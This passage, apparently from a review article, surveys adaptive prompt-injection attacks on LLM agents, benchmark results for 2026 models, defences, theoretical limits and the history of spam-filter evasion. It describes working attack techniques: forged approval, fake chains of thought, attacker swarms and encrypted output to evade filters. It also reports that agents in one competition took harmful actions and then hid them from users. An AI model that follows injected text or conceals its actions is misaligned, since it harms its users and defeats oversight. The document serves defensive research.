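Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. It had 40 challenges, each combining an AgentDojo task with one of ten models and sometimes one of five defences. Entrants typed a payload, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. Shorter successful payloads earned more points, which encouraged entrants to keep trying new ideas after their first success.

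The entrants beat every challenge, although most individual attempts failed. Against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, for example, only 0.2% to 0.3% of attempts succeeded. (For GPT-5 behind the Protect AI filter, the published rate is 0.0%, presumably because of rounding.)

People and the evolutionary search both attacked the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries. But this compares a crowd with a single run of one program. Only three entrants attempted all 29 scenarios, and the best of them succeeded in 75% while the other two did worse than the search. The search was therefore already about as good as a capable individual. GPT-Red has since outdone human competitors.

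### What repeated attempts add

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had already used gradient searches to break eight defences, including filters, warnings in the prompt and fine-tuning. They tested 100 cases on agents built on two small open models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B, with full access to the weights of the agents and the defences. The attack success rate exceeded 50% against every defence. For instance, fine-tuning Vicuna on attacks it had resisted cut the success rate of ordinary injections from 56% to 12%, but the search raised it above 50% again.

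To beat a filter, Zhan and colleagues looked for a string that lowered two losses together:

*w* × L_attack + (1 − *w*) × L_detect

The first loss falls as the agent becomes more likely to make the attacker's tool call, and the second falls as the filter becomes more likely to classify the text as harmless. The weight *w* sets the balance between them. When the agent and the filter split text into different tokens, the search alternated between the two losses. The same string could fool both models. A fine-tuned filter that had caught 61% of the original injections caught 1% of the optimised injections aimed at one agent and 10% of those aimed at the other.

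*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how repeated attempts affect newer models. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders. The attacker had up to 15 attempts and remembered what had happened in each one, while the defender started afresh every time. Someone can do the same in practice by opening a new session after each failure.

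| Defender | Broken on the first attempt | Broken within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Persistence alone could explain the rise for Claude Opus 4.6 if each attempt had a 0.55% chance of success. To test this, Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios, where attackers had 15 attempts per contest whether or not they could see their earlier ones. Attackers won 13 of 36 contests when they could see them and none of 36 when they couldn't. In those scenarios, at least, nearly all the gain came from learning from earlier attempts.

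The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth attempt, so these figures are not upper limits. They also average very uneven results. In a larger follow-up, attackers got Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal a protected password in 30 of 60 contests, but never got it to accept a paper based on forged reviewer scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed the password in only 3 of 60 and accepted the paper in 26. The defenders had no tools, so the benchmark measures their judgement and not the damage a working agent could do.

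### The precedent of image recognition

Research on image classifiers went through the same cycle in the 2010s. An adversarial example is an image altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Nasr and colleagues, several of whom worked on this problem, recall that leading conferences kept publishing defences that then failed against variants of simple, known attacks. The attacks in one 2017 paper defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

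Breaking defences for image classifiers took little effort. Pixel values change smoothly, so a gradient reliably shows how to alter an image, and a short program could find attacks better than any person. Gradients work much less well on text, so human attackers still matter there. Language models are harder to attack than image classifiers in this respect, but someone who sends an email can write anything, whereas an image attacker usually has to stay close to an original picture.

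Training on a fixed set of altered images, or on weakly optimised ones, also failed against adaptive attacks. Searching for the worst alterations during training, as in the min-max formula of the previous section, did give meaningful robustness, but only against the kind of alteration used in training. A classifier trained to withstand slight changes to every pixel may still fail on a rotated picture.

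Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, tried the equivalent for prompt injection. For each training example, one language model proposed eight payloads at a time over 30 rounds, another judged how well each had worked on the current version of the defender, and the defender then trained on the best of the 240. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for Llama 3.1 8B. They also changed SecAlign's loss to

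L = −log σ( β log [π(*g* | *x*) / π₀(*g* | *x*₀)] − β log [π(*b* | *x*) / π₀(*b* | *x*₀)] )

where *x* is the input with the injection and *x*₀ is the same input without it. SecAlign compares the model in training with a frozen copy that also reads the injection. The frozen copy often obeys the injection, so it gives the bad response *b* a high probability, and the model can satisfy the loss by doing somewhat better than that. The frozen copy in *SecPO* never sees the injection and so gives *b* a very low probability. The loss therefore stays high until the model has almost stopped considering *b*.

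They then attacked the larger Qwen3.6 27B with the evolutionary search that Nasr and colleagues had used, allowing 800 attempts in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The search succeeded in 81.3% of the scenarios against the undefended model, 78.8% after Meta SecAlign's training and 8.8% after the new training. The model with the new training did about as well as the original on ordinary tasks.

This is a large improvement, and it took only a modest amount of computing. To save time, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen on payloads optimised against the smaller Llama model. This still worked well, which suggests that the attacks used in training don't have to target the model being trained. But the search still broke seven of the 80 scenarios, and every adaptive attacker in the main tests was a language model. No large group of people has yet attacked the trained model, and human attackers beat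 every challenge in the earlier competition.

### Were the tests fair to the defences?

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large computing budget, arguing that a defence isn't secure if a few days on a cluster can break it. The evolutionary search needed little of that budget. Across the various pairs of model and defence, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, which a hobbyist could afford. The gradient and reinforcement-learning attacks took far more work, so their results are more likely to exaggerate the danger from real attackers, who have to pay for their computing.

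The attackers also got a lot of feedback, which is a better reason for caution. They could read the target's responses, and when they attacked a filter they also saw its confidence score. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant sees neither and has to rehearse on another copy of the model. Jain and colleagues tested how well this works by replaying sequences of payloads that had already succeeded. They worked again on the same model in 67% of trials, but on a different model in only 12%. Rehearsal is therefore much more effective for an attacker who knows which model the victim uses than for one who has to guess.

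The headline results can also be criticised for testing defences one at a time, when companies combine them. Nasr and colleagues did test some combinations. The search broke Meta SecAlign alone in 96% of scenarios, and in 64% when PIGuard screened its input. Adding PIGuard also raised the median number of queries from 37 to 93, but it cut task completion from 73% to 38%, a loss few users would accept. The tests left out agents that fix their plan before reading any outside text, because that design would have made the attacks fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The results are evidence only against defences that depend on recognising an attack.

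The age and size of the models matter more. StruQ and the defences that Zhan and colleagues broke ran on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than those in current products. Even in 2025, GPT-5 Mini resisted the evolutionary search better than the other models tested. The search broke it in 75% of scenarios when it had no added defence, compared with 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer models that Jain and colleagues tested did better still, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The 96% success rate against Meta SecAlign therefore does not predict the rate against the best models of 2026.

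Newer models can still fail badly against a different kind of payload. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to an assistant running on the same model. The user had asked only for a summary, and the attacker's goal was to make the assistant send a reply. Ordinary emails that claimed the assistant had permission worked 0.67% of the time. When the attacker instead forged evidence that the user had already approved the reply, and revised it after each failure, it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, with up to three series of 15 attempts in each.

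The first email in a series worked 61.4% of the time, so most of the gain came from the choice of lie rather than the search. The same emails, unchanged, worked on GPT-5.4 63.3% of the time. The test was hard for the models because the system prompt told the assistant to send replies without asking whenever that seemed appropriate, and because an unwanted reply is a mild harm. But many people want an assistant that sends replies without asking.

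### What a guarantee would need

To meet the impossibility standard, a defence needs a guarantee that covers every attack in some defined set. For image classifiers, certified robustness provides such a guarantee for all images within a given distance of the original. The best-known method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the classifier's most common answer. A small change to the image barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority.

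SmoothLLM adapts the idea to jailbreaks. It makes *N* copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and goes by what the model does with the majority. If the attack fails on each copy independently with probability *q*, the chance that it fails overall is

P(attack fails) = Σ (from *t* = ⌈*N*/2⌉ to *N*) C(*N*, *t*) *q*^*t* (1 − *q*)^(*N*−*t*)

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With ten copies and *q* = 0.8, this is 99.4%. The proof, set out in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), calculates *q* by assuming that an attack always fails once *k* of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this by allowing a small probability that the altered attack still works. Either version suits the fragile nonsense strings that GCG produces. Neither suits a payload in plain English, which a model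 can read despite a few typing errors. Other methods hide random words instead of changing characters, but *CluCERT* (2025) notes that their certificates don't help against attacks that keep the meaning and change the wording.

These methods also assume that the attacker makes a small change to an honest text, whereas the sender of a malicious email writes all of it. *SMSR* (2026) has a more suitable bound for agents that store memories from earlier sessions, because it depends on how many stored entries the attacker controls, whatever they contain. This can work when an agent draws on many sources and most are honest, but it can't protect a user who asks for a summary of one malicious email.

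Other researchers have tried to prove that some guarantees are impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Training makes α, the weight of the bad part, very small. But every sentence the model reads that is typical of the bad part raises the odds that the bad part will write what comes next. If each sentence multiplies those odds by about e^β, then after *n* sentences they are roughly α × e^(β*n*), which eventually becomes large however small α was. The theorem states that a prompt of

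*n* = (1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences is enough to bring the model's average behaviour within ε of the bad part's. From experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log 1/α is between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, that means between about one and seven sentences. Making the bad behaviour a hundred times rarer would add less than one sentence to the attack.

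The theorem assumes that the model is such a mixture, that the two parts stay distinguishable, and that the bad part stays bad whatever it reads. It doesn't apply if training removes the behaviour completely. It also concerns prompts in general, and a model trained to treat tool results differently from its user's words might not shift in the same way after reading an email. Applying the theorem to prompt injection therefore needs a further argument.

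Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, deal with injection directly. They consider models that process trusted and untrusted text through the same internal representations, and ask how well anything could tell from a representation which kind of text it came from. If the two kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

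½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sets of representations have identical distributions and 1 when they don't overlap at all. Any overlap makes some errors unavoidable. This rules out perfect prevention in such models, but a small enough overlap could make errors extremely rare. The result also assumes that nothing enforces a separation between the two kinds of text, so its force depends on how much overlap remains after a developer adds markers that outsiders can't forge.

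Filters also have limits. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that what an arbitrary program will do is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can predict it correctly in every case. Fred Cohen's earlier proof about computer viruses is similar. This doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, but the paper's second result does. If a model can encrypt its output on request and the recipient can decrypt it, a filter that doesn't know the code can't distinguish a forbidden message from a harmless one, so it has to allow everything or block everything. This result assumes that the model encrypts correctly. It concerns users who want forbidden answers, but an injected agent could disguise stolen data in the same way. A filter could block anything it can't read, but that would also block some legitimate uses.

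Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that no fast filter on a model's input can protect every possible model. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve, are secure. An attacker hides an instruction in such a puzzle, and a model with enough time solves it and obeys, while a much faster filter sees only what looks like a normal prompt. Because the proof uses a model built specially to solve these puzzles, it leaves open whether a fast filter could protect a particular commercial model.

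The theorem most relevant to agents applies however the model works. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian consider an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. Suppose the agent sees the same information whether the claim is true or false, and pays with probability *p*. It then wrongly pays a false claim with probability *p* and wrongly fails to pay a true one with probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more, and no amount of training can lower both. A human assistant would face the same problem. The theorem stops applying if the agent can tell the two cases apart, for example by looking up the approval in a record that the sender cannot edit.

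## How well the models of 2026 resist

These theorems don't give a failure rate for any particular model, so researchers have to measure it by attacking the model. In 2026 tests, the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google withstood nearly all the attacks that had worked on their predecessors, yet a team of AI agents got past Google's best model in about a third of test scenarios.

### Two public competitions

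In 2025 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, invited the public to attack 50 agents from ten leading developers. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that the attackers produced 60,000 violations of the agents' rules. Such violations include posting a password on social media and erasing a home directory. Zou puts the attack success rate at 100% but also says that one chat in 25 produced a violation. Both figures can be true if the 100% is the share of targets that someone eventually broke.

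Gray Swan's next large contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, supplied the email example at the start. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with ordinary tools, 15 involved coding agents, and eight involved agents that control a computer by looking at its screen. Attacks succeeded most often against agents with ordinary tools (4.8%) and least often against coding agents (2.5%), perhaps because the coding scenarios came from real transcripts and looked more like the models' training.

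In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and then hid it from the user in its final message. The published rates therefore understate how often agents took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its published rate. Claude Opus 4.5 hid the action only about 24% of the time when it took it, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts, compared with a published rate of 0.5%.

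Other rules made the models look weaker than finished products. The organisers asked developers to turn off their filters, and they also turned off most models' reasoning, the text a model can write before it acts. Reasoning may help a little. When Dziemian and colleagues later replayed successful attacks on two versions of the open model Kimi K2, 30% worked on the version that reasons first and 35% on the version that doesn't.

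General ability explained little of the difference in resistance between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between GPQA score and attack success was weak and could easily be due to chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's ability. If so, developers can improve resistance without waiting for more capable models.

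The most successful type of attack, a fake chain of thought, worked in 4.3% of attempts. GPT-Red also found this attack. Telling the model to stop thinking about safety worked almost as often, as did promising rewards or threatening punishment. None of these attacks takes much technical skill.

Successes against each model, even the most resistant, rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. But the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so someone with a winning text could change a few words and succeed again. The rise therefore doesn't mean that attackers kept breaking new scenarios. For example, one person wrote 63 successful versions of a text telling the model that it was inside a simulation with its own control panel. Between them, these versions worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

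Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the easiest models to attack, worked on Opus. An attacker who doesn't know which model a victim uses would therefore do well to develop attacks on the most resistant model available. Those attacks could still fail, since an attack that had worked once on a Claude or GPT model sometimes failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated it on the same model.

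### Old attacks stop working

A fixed set of attacks quickly becomes less effective against newer models. In the same replay, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 16% worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the competition's attacks worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, and none worked on GPT-5.6.

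Replays like these are weak evidence of how well a model resists new attacks. Gray Swan also gave participating developers the attacks that had succeeded against their own models, so they may have trained some later models on part of the test.

Developers also publish results, some from adaptive attacks, in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was still easy to break when it controlled a computer. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures, which show that the attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200.

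Later Claude models did much better. On a benchmark of 19 scenarios from the 2025 competition, a single attempt against Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 0.1% of the time, and the rate stayed near zero with 100 attempts, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the model's system card. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan test of prompt injection. In Anthropic's coding tests, which allowed 200 adaptive attempts per scenario, the attack success rate was 0.41% for Mythos 5 and 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026). The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that resistance to indirect injection improved again in the next version.

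Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones in OpenAI's October tests. About one in 35 indirect injections therefore still worked. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since.

### A swarm of attacking agents

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubted that such scores meant the problem was nearly solved. They built a new set of scenarios and a stronger attacker.

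Gemini generated the test's 249 tools, which cover 53 areas of life, and then its 100 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to book a chemistry tutoring session. The agent also has health-tracking tools, which it doesn't need for this task. The attacker can add text to the booking tool's reply, and has to make the agent record a particular blood pressure and heart rate. The attack succeeds only if the agent calls the right tool in its next turn, with nearly every detail correct.

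Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless goals for the injected instructions, such as recording a heart rate. A model may refuse to wire money to a stranger because the request resembles theft, whereas a harmless goal tests whether it follows instructions only from the right source. They add that harmless steps can combine to cause harm. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine maintenance, but together they amount to ransomware.

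The attacker is a swarm of 16 agents running on the same model, in eight teams of two. Each team starts with a description of one strategy and examples of payloads that have used it successfully. The agents then repeat these steps:

1. An agent writes a payload and tries it on the defender.
2. It receives a score and a record of what the defender did. The score gives partial credit. For example, calling the right tool with one of three values wrong earns 0.82 out of 1.
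3. It can post notes for its teammate, read summaries of the other teams' notes, and look up the best payloads so far.
4. It revises its payload and tries again, up to 20 times.

The swarm therefore has at most 320 queries per scenario, and it stops as soon as one payload works. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences Google normally places around its Gemini models, and in the main tests they hid the defender's reasoning from the attackers. The table shows the attack resistance rate over the 100 scenarios, with the attacking model at the top of each column.

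| Defender | 3.6 Flash, 150 queries | 3.7 Flash, 150 queries | 3.8 Flash, 150 queries | 4 Argon, 150 queries | 4 Argon, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
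| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 7% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted the three weaker attackers in every scenario, so a developer who tested it only against those might have thought the problem was solved. Against a swarm of copies of itself, it resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 queries and 66% after 320. The last three models in the table, which have published weights, do well on ordinary tests of ability, but each resisted in only one scenario out of 100 at the full budget.

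The three Flash models were about equally good as attackers, and Argon was far better than any of them. Kurakin and colleagues found from the records of Argon's attacks that its agents checked the shared list of best payloads more often and converged on promising ideas sooner. They were also better at making the attacker's tool call look necessary for the user's task, and at rewording payloads that seemed to arouse suspicion.

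Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each try to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. The two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that models that are better at prompt injection also tend to be better at other kinds of hacking. They base this on Argon also scoring far higher than four other attackers on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. The evidence is thin, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each broke Argon in roughly 3% of scenarios within 150 queries, even though GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32%.

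That 3% is probably closer to what an outsider could achieve now, because anyone can download GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. Kurakin and colleagues ran Argon as an attacker without its safety classifiers, which ordinary customers can't switch off. Defenders will lose this advantage once a downloadable model attacks as well as Argon does.

Hiding the defender's reasoning also helped. When the 3.8 Flash swarm could read the defender's reasoning, Argon's resistance fell from 100% to 92%, and 3.8 Flash's fell from 73% to 61%.

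### What happens when the attacker keeps its successes

Kurakin and colleagues filled the swarm's store of strategies by attacking an older Gemini model, then kept it fixed during the main tests. The swarm therefore could not carry lessons from one scenario to the next, whereas real attackers can.

Kurakin and colleagues therefore tried starting with an empty store of strategies. Whenever the swarm broke a scenario, a language model compared the winning payload with the strategies already in the store. If the payload matched none, the model added a description of the new strategy for later teams to use. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the defender in all these tests, and the table shows how often it resisted 150 queries.

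| Attacker | Empty store, never updated | Prepared store, never updated | Store that starts empty and grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% | 34% | 5% |

The prepared store helped the weaker attacker but made almost no difference to Argon, which could presumably work out the same strategies without it. Argon benefited much more from the growing store, which cut the defender's resistance from 35% to 5%. The strategies in the growing store came from successes against the current defender rather than an older model, so they probably captured that defender's weaknesses. The 5% is an average over the whole run, including the early scenarios, when the store held little or nothing.

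This may be the most worrying result in the study, because it shows how much an attacker can gain by moving from one target to the next. Kurakin and colleagues didn't report the same test with Argon as the defender. Argon's 66% resistance was therefore measured against an attacker that didn't save its successful attacks, and it might be considerably lower against one that accumulated them.

### Luck, difficulty and learning

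At the 0.5% success rate that people achieved against Claude Opus 4.5, the chance of at least one success in 150 independent attempts would be

1 − 0.995^150 ≈ 53%

The Argon swarm broke Argon in only 13% of scenarios within that many queries. If the attempts were independent, about one in 1,100 would succeed.

Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers break the easy scenarios early, so later attempts succeed less often. This happened in the computer-use tests of Claude Opus 4.6 that Vachhani describes. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, but the attacker still failed 21.4% of the time after 200 attempts.

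Like Jain and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues found that refining an attack after each failure worked better than making the same number of separate attempts, especially when the attacker could make many queries.

The swarm's results can be checked for signs of learning too. Argon resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 queries. If the swarm had gone on breaking the remaining scenarios at the same rate, the share left after 320 queries would have been

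0.87^(320/150) ≈ 74%

The swarm of agents broke 13 scenarios with its first 150 queries and 21 more with the next 170, leaving only 66% unbroken. It broke more in the second round even though the easiest had presumably already been broken, which suggests that the notes and shared payloads were helping the agents improve.

With only 100 scenarios, chance could explain a gap of this size. The same calculation for Gemini 3.8 Flash predicts that 10% of scenarios would remain unbroken after 320 queries, and 10% did. Neither result shows the attack becoming less effective as queries increased, so Argon's resistance would probably have fallen below 66% if the swarm had been allowed more queries.

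### Evidence that automated attacks are often weak

Many automated attacks do much worse than the swarm. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested two well-known methods on 80 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. One was GCG, the gradient method described earlier. The other was Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which language models write and score payloads, much as in Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search.

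TAP succeeded about 45% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but less than 5% of the time against GPT-5. Fake urgent orders from an administrator often worked on Qwen on the first try, while GPT-5 usually ignored them and continued its task. GCG strings that Hofer and colleagues optimised on open models worked on GPT-5 less than 1% of the time. Even on Qwen, GCG did no better than a version that picked its replacement tokens at random.

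These results are good news for the larger models, but Hofer and colleagues ran each search four times, and the repeated runs give reason for caution. When the search looked for one payload that could serve many tasks, at least one of the four runs succeeded in 30% of the 80 combinations. An attacker could therefore break a fairly wide range of targets by restarting the search a few times, even though the average success rate was 4.7%.

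The attacker in these searches didn't need to know exactly what the user had asked for. Against GPT-5, payloads written for many tasks succeeded as often on average as payloads written for one known task. This weakens the objection that tests of prompt injection give attackers unrealistically detailed knowledge. But the general payloads never worked on GPT-5 in travel booking, the one area left out of the search, so an attacker still needs some idea of what the agent does.

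Hofer and colleagues also found that the success rate depended heavily on which model wrote the attacks. When GPT-5 wrote the general payloads, 4.7% of attacks on GPT-5 succeeded, compared with only 0.4% when the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote them. GPT-5-mini sometimes refused to write an attack, and some of the payloads that models wrote included a warning to the target not to trust them. The search was also much simpler than the swarm. The low success rates therefore fit with what Kurakin and colleagues found, since GPT-5 was hard to break with the attackers of 2025, just as Argon was with 3.8 Flash.

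### Why the published rates can't be ranked

The figures of 0.41% for Mythos 5, 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol and 34% for Gemini 4 Argon come from different tests, so they don't show that Mythos 5 is the safest of the three. The 34% is the share of scenarios that a swarm broke with up to 320 queries each, using harmless goals. Anthropic's figure comes from coding tasks and a different attacker, and OpenAI's comes from its own set of injections. Kurakin and colleagues didn't run the swarm on any Claude or GPT model.

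Even the two results for Gemini are hard to reconcile. Fewer than 1% of the competition's attacks worked on recent Gemini models, while the swarm succeeded against the best of them in a third of scenarios. Part of the difference must come from the attacker, since weaker swarms failed completely in the same scenarios. But Kurakin and colleagues also changed the goals, and Argon might have resisted the same swarm more often if the actions had been plainly harmful, which they didn't test.

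A smaller experiment in the same study shows how much such choices can matter. Kurakin and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with Google's outside defences on and only 25 queries per scenario. The attack succeeded in six scenarios (7.5%), and an older public attack, run for comparison, succeeded in two. When GLM-5.3 attacked the same model in the new scenarios, with those defences off and 150 queries, it succeeded in 89%.

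Comparisons within one test are much safer. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10 of 100 scenarios and Gemini 4 Argon in 66, with the same attacker, scenarios and number of queries. That is a large improvement, though the rates may differ for an agent reading someone's real email.

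## How spam filters lost accuracy as spammers adapted

Researchers have tested language models against adaptive attackers for only a few years. The record for email spam is much longer, and spammers earned money when their messages got through. Spam grew from about 10% of all email in 1998 to as much as 80% by 2007, yet by then only a small fraction of it reached people's inboxes. Individual filters kept losing accuracy during those years, and email providers kept retraining them.

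### How a learned filter scores a message

Many early spam filters used a method called naive Bayes. People label a collection of messages as spam or good, and the program counts how often each word appears in each group. For a new message containing the words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, it then calculates

log [P(spam | message) / P(good | message)] = log [P(spam) / P(good)] + Σᵢ log [P(*w*ᵢ | spam) / P(*w*ᵢ | good)]

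The left side is the log-odds that the message is spam, which is zero when spam and good mail are equally likely. The first term on the right depends on the share of all mail that is spam. Each word adds to the total if it is more common in spam than in good mail, and subtracts from it if it is less common. The method is "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently within spam and within good mail.

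Because the score is a sum, a spammer can offset suspicious words without removing them. Suppose the filter gives an advertisement a 99% chance of being spam. Its log-odds are log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. The spammer adds seven words, each half as common in spam as in good mail. Each contributes log(1/2), or about −0.69, so the total falls to about −0.26 and the chance of spam to 44%.

Real filters are easier to fool than this. Losing a good message is worse than letting spam through, so a filter might block only messages with at least a 90% chance of being spam. Four such words are then enough to get a message through. The independence assumption also helps the spammer, because seven words copied from one sentence about a meeting count as seven separate pieces of evidence even though they tend to occur together.

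### Good-word attacks

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words a spammer would need to add to get spam past a filter. They trained two filters, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both methods add up a weight for each word, but maximum entropy adjusts all the weights together to classify the training messages as accurately as possible.

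A spammer who can't query the filter has to guess which words to add to a message. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers were already using them. Common English words got messages past the filter, but a message usually needed more than a thousand of them. The best guesses were words that are frequent in ordinary English text, such as news articles, but rare in spam.

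A spammer with an account on the same service can do much better by testing messages against the filter. Lowd and Meek's program started with a legitimate message and changed it one word at a time until the filter classified it as spam. Because this message was only barely spam, the program could add dictionary words to it one by one and keep any that made the filter accept it again. A slower version also worked out which of these words had the most effect. Both versions only needed to know whether the filter had blocked a message.

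The table shows how many added words got half of the blocked spam through, and how many queries it took to find them.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 112 words, no queries | 149 words, no queries |
| First good words found | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
| Most effective words found | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

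The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less ordinary spam than naive Bayes, but it was far easier to defeat once the attacker could query it. It gave some words very large weights, which made it more accurate on ordinary mail but also gave the attacker more to exploit. Accuracy on a fixed test was therefore a poor predictor of resistance to an adaptive attacker, as it later was for language models.

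Retraining was the only effective remedy that Lowd and Meek found. The attacks had cut the amount of spam that the filters blocked by between 63% and nearly 100%. They then retrained the filters with 5,000 extra messages, in which the spam contained good words. The retrained filters blocked almost exactly as much of the altered spam as the old ones had blocked of the original spam. But the attacker in this test kept using words chosen to beat the old filters. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that providers can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

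Training a separate filter for each user would make it harder for spammers to find words that make spam look legitimate. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposal to treat common words as neutral and rely on words that an outsider is unlikely to know the recipient uses. A spammer could still guess some of these words, but would have to guess separately for each recipient.

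### Filtering as a game

Retraining responds to attacks that have already happened. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues asked whether a filter could anticipate them instead. They modeled filtering as a game in which the spammer loses something with each change to a message and gains something with each message delivered. The spammer looks for the changes that would get a message past the filter with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain from delivery.

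A filter that knows this can work backwards. Let A(*x*) be the message that the spammer would send in place of the original spam *x*. The probability of seeing a particular message *x*′ as spam is then

P_A(*x*′ | spam) = Σ P(*x* | spam), summed over every *x* for which A(*x*) = *x*′

The filter therefore asks which spam messages someone could have disguised as the one it has received, and adds up their probabilities.

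Dalvi and colleagues tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, which included 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of them. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481, while the new filter, which anticipated the changes, missed 93. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164. The new filter blocked at most one good message in either test.

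This success depended on knowing the spammer's costs and methods, and on assuming that the spammer knew the ordinary filter perfectly and didn't expect it to change. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to beat it.

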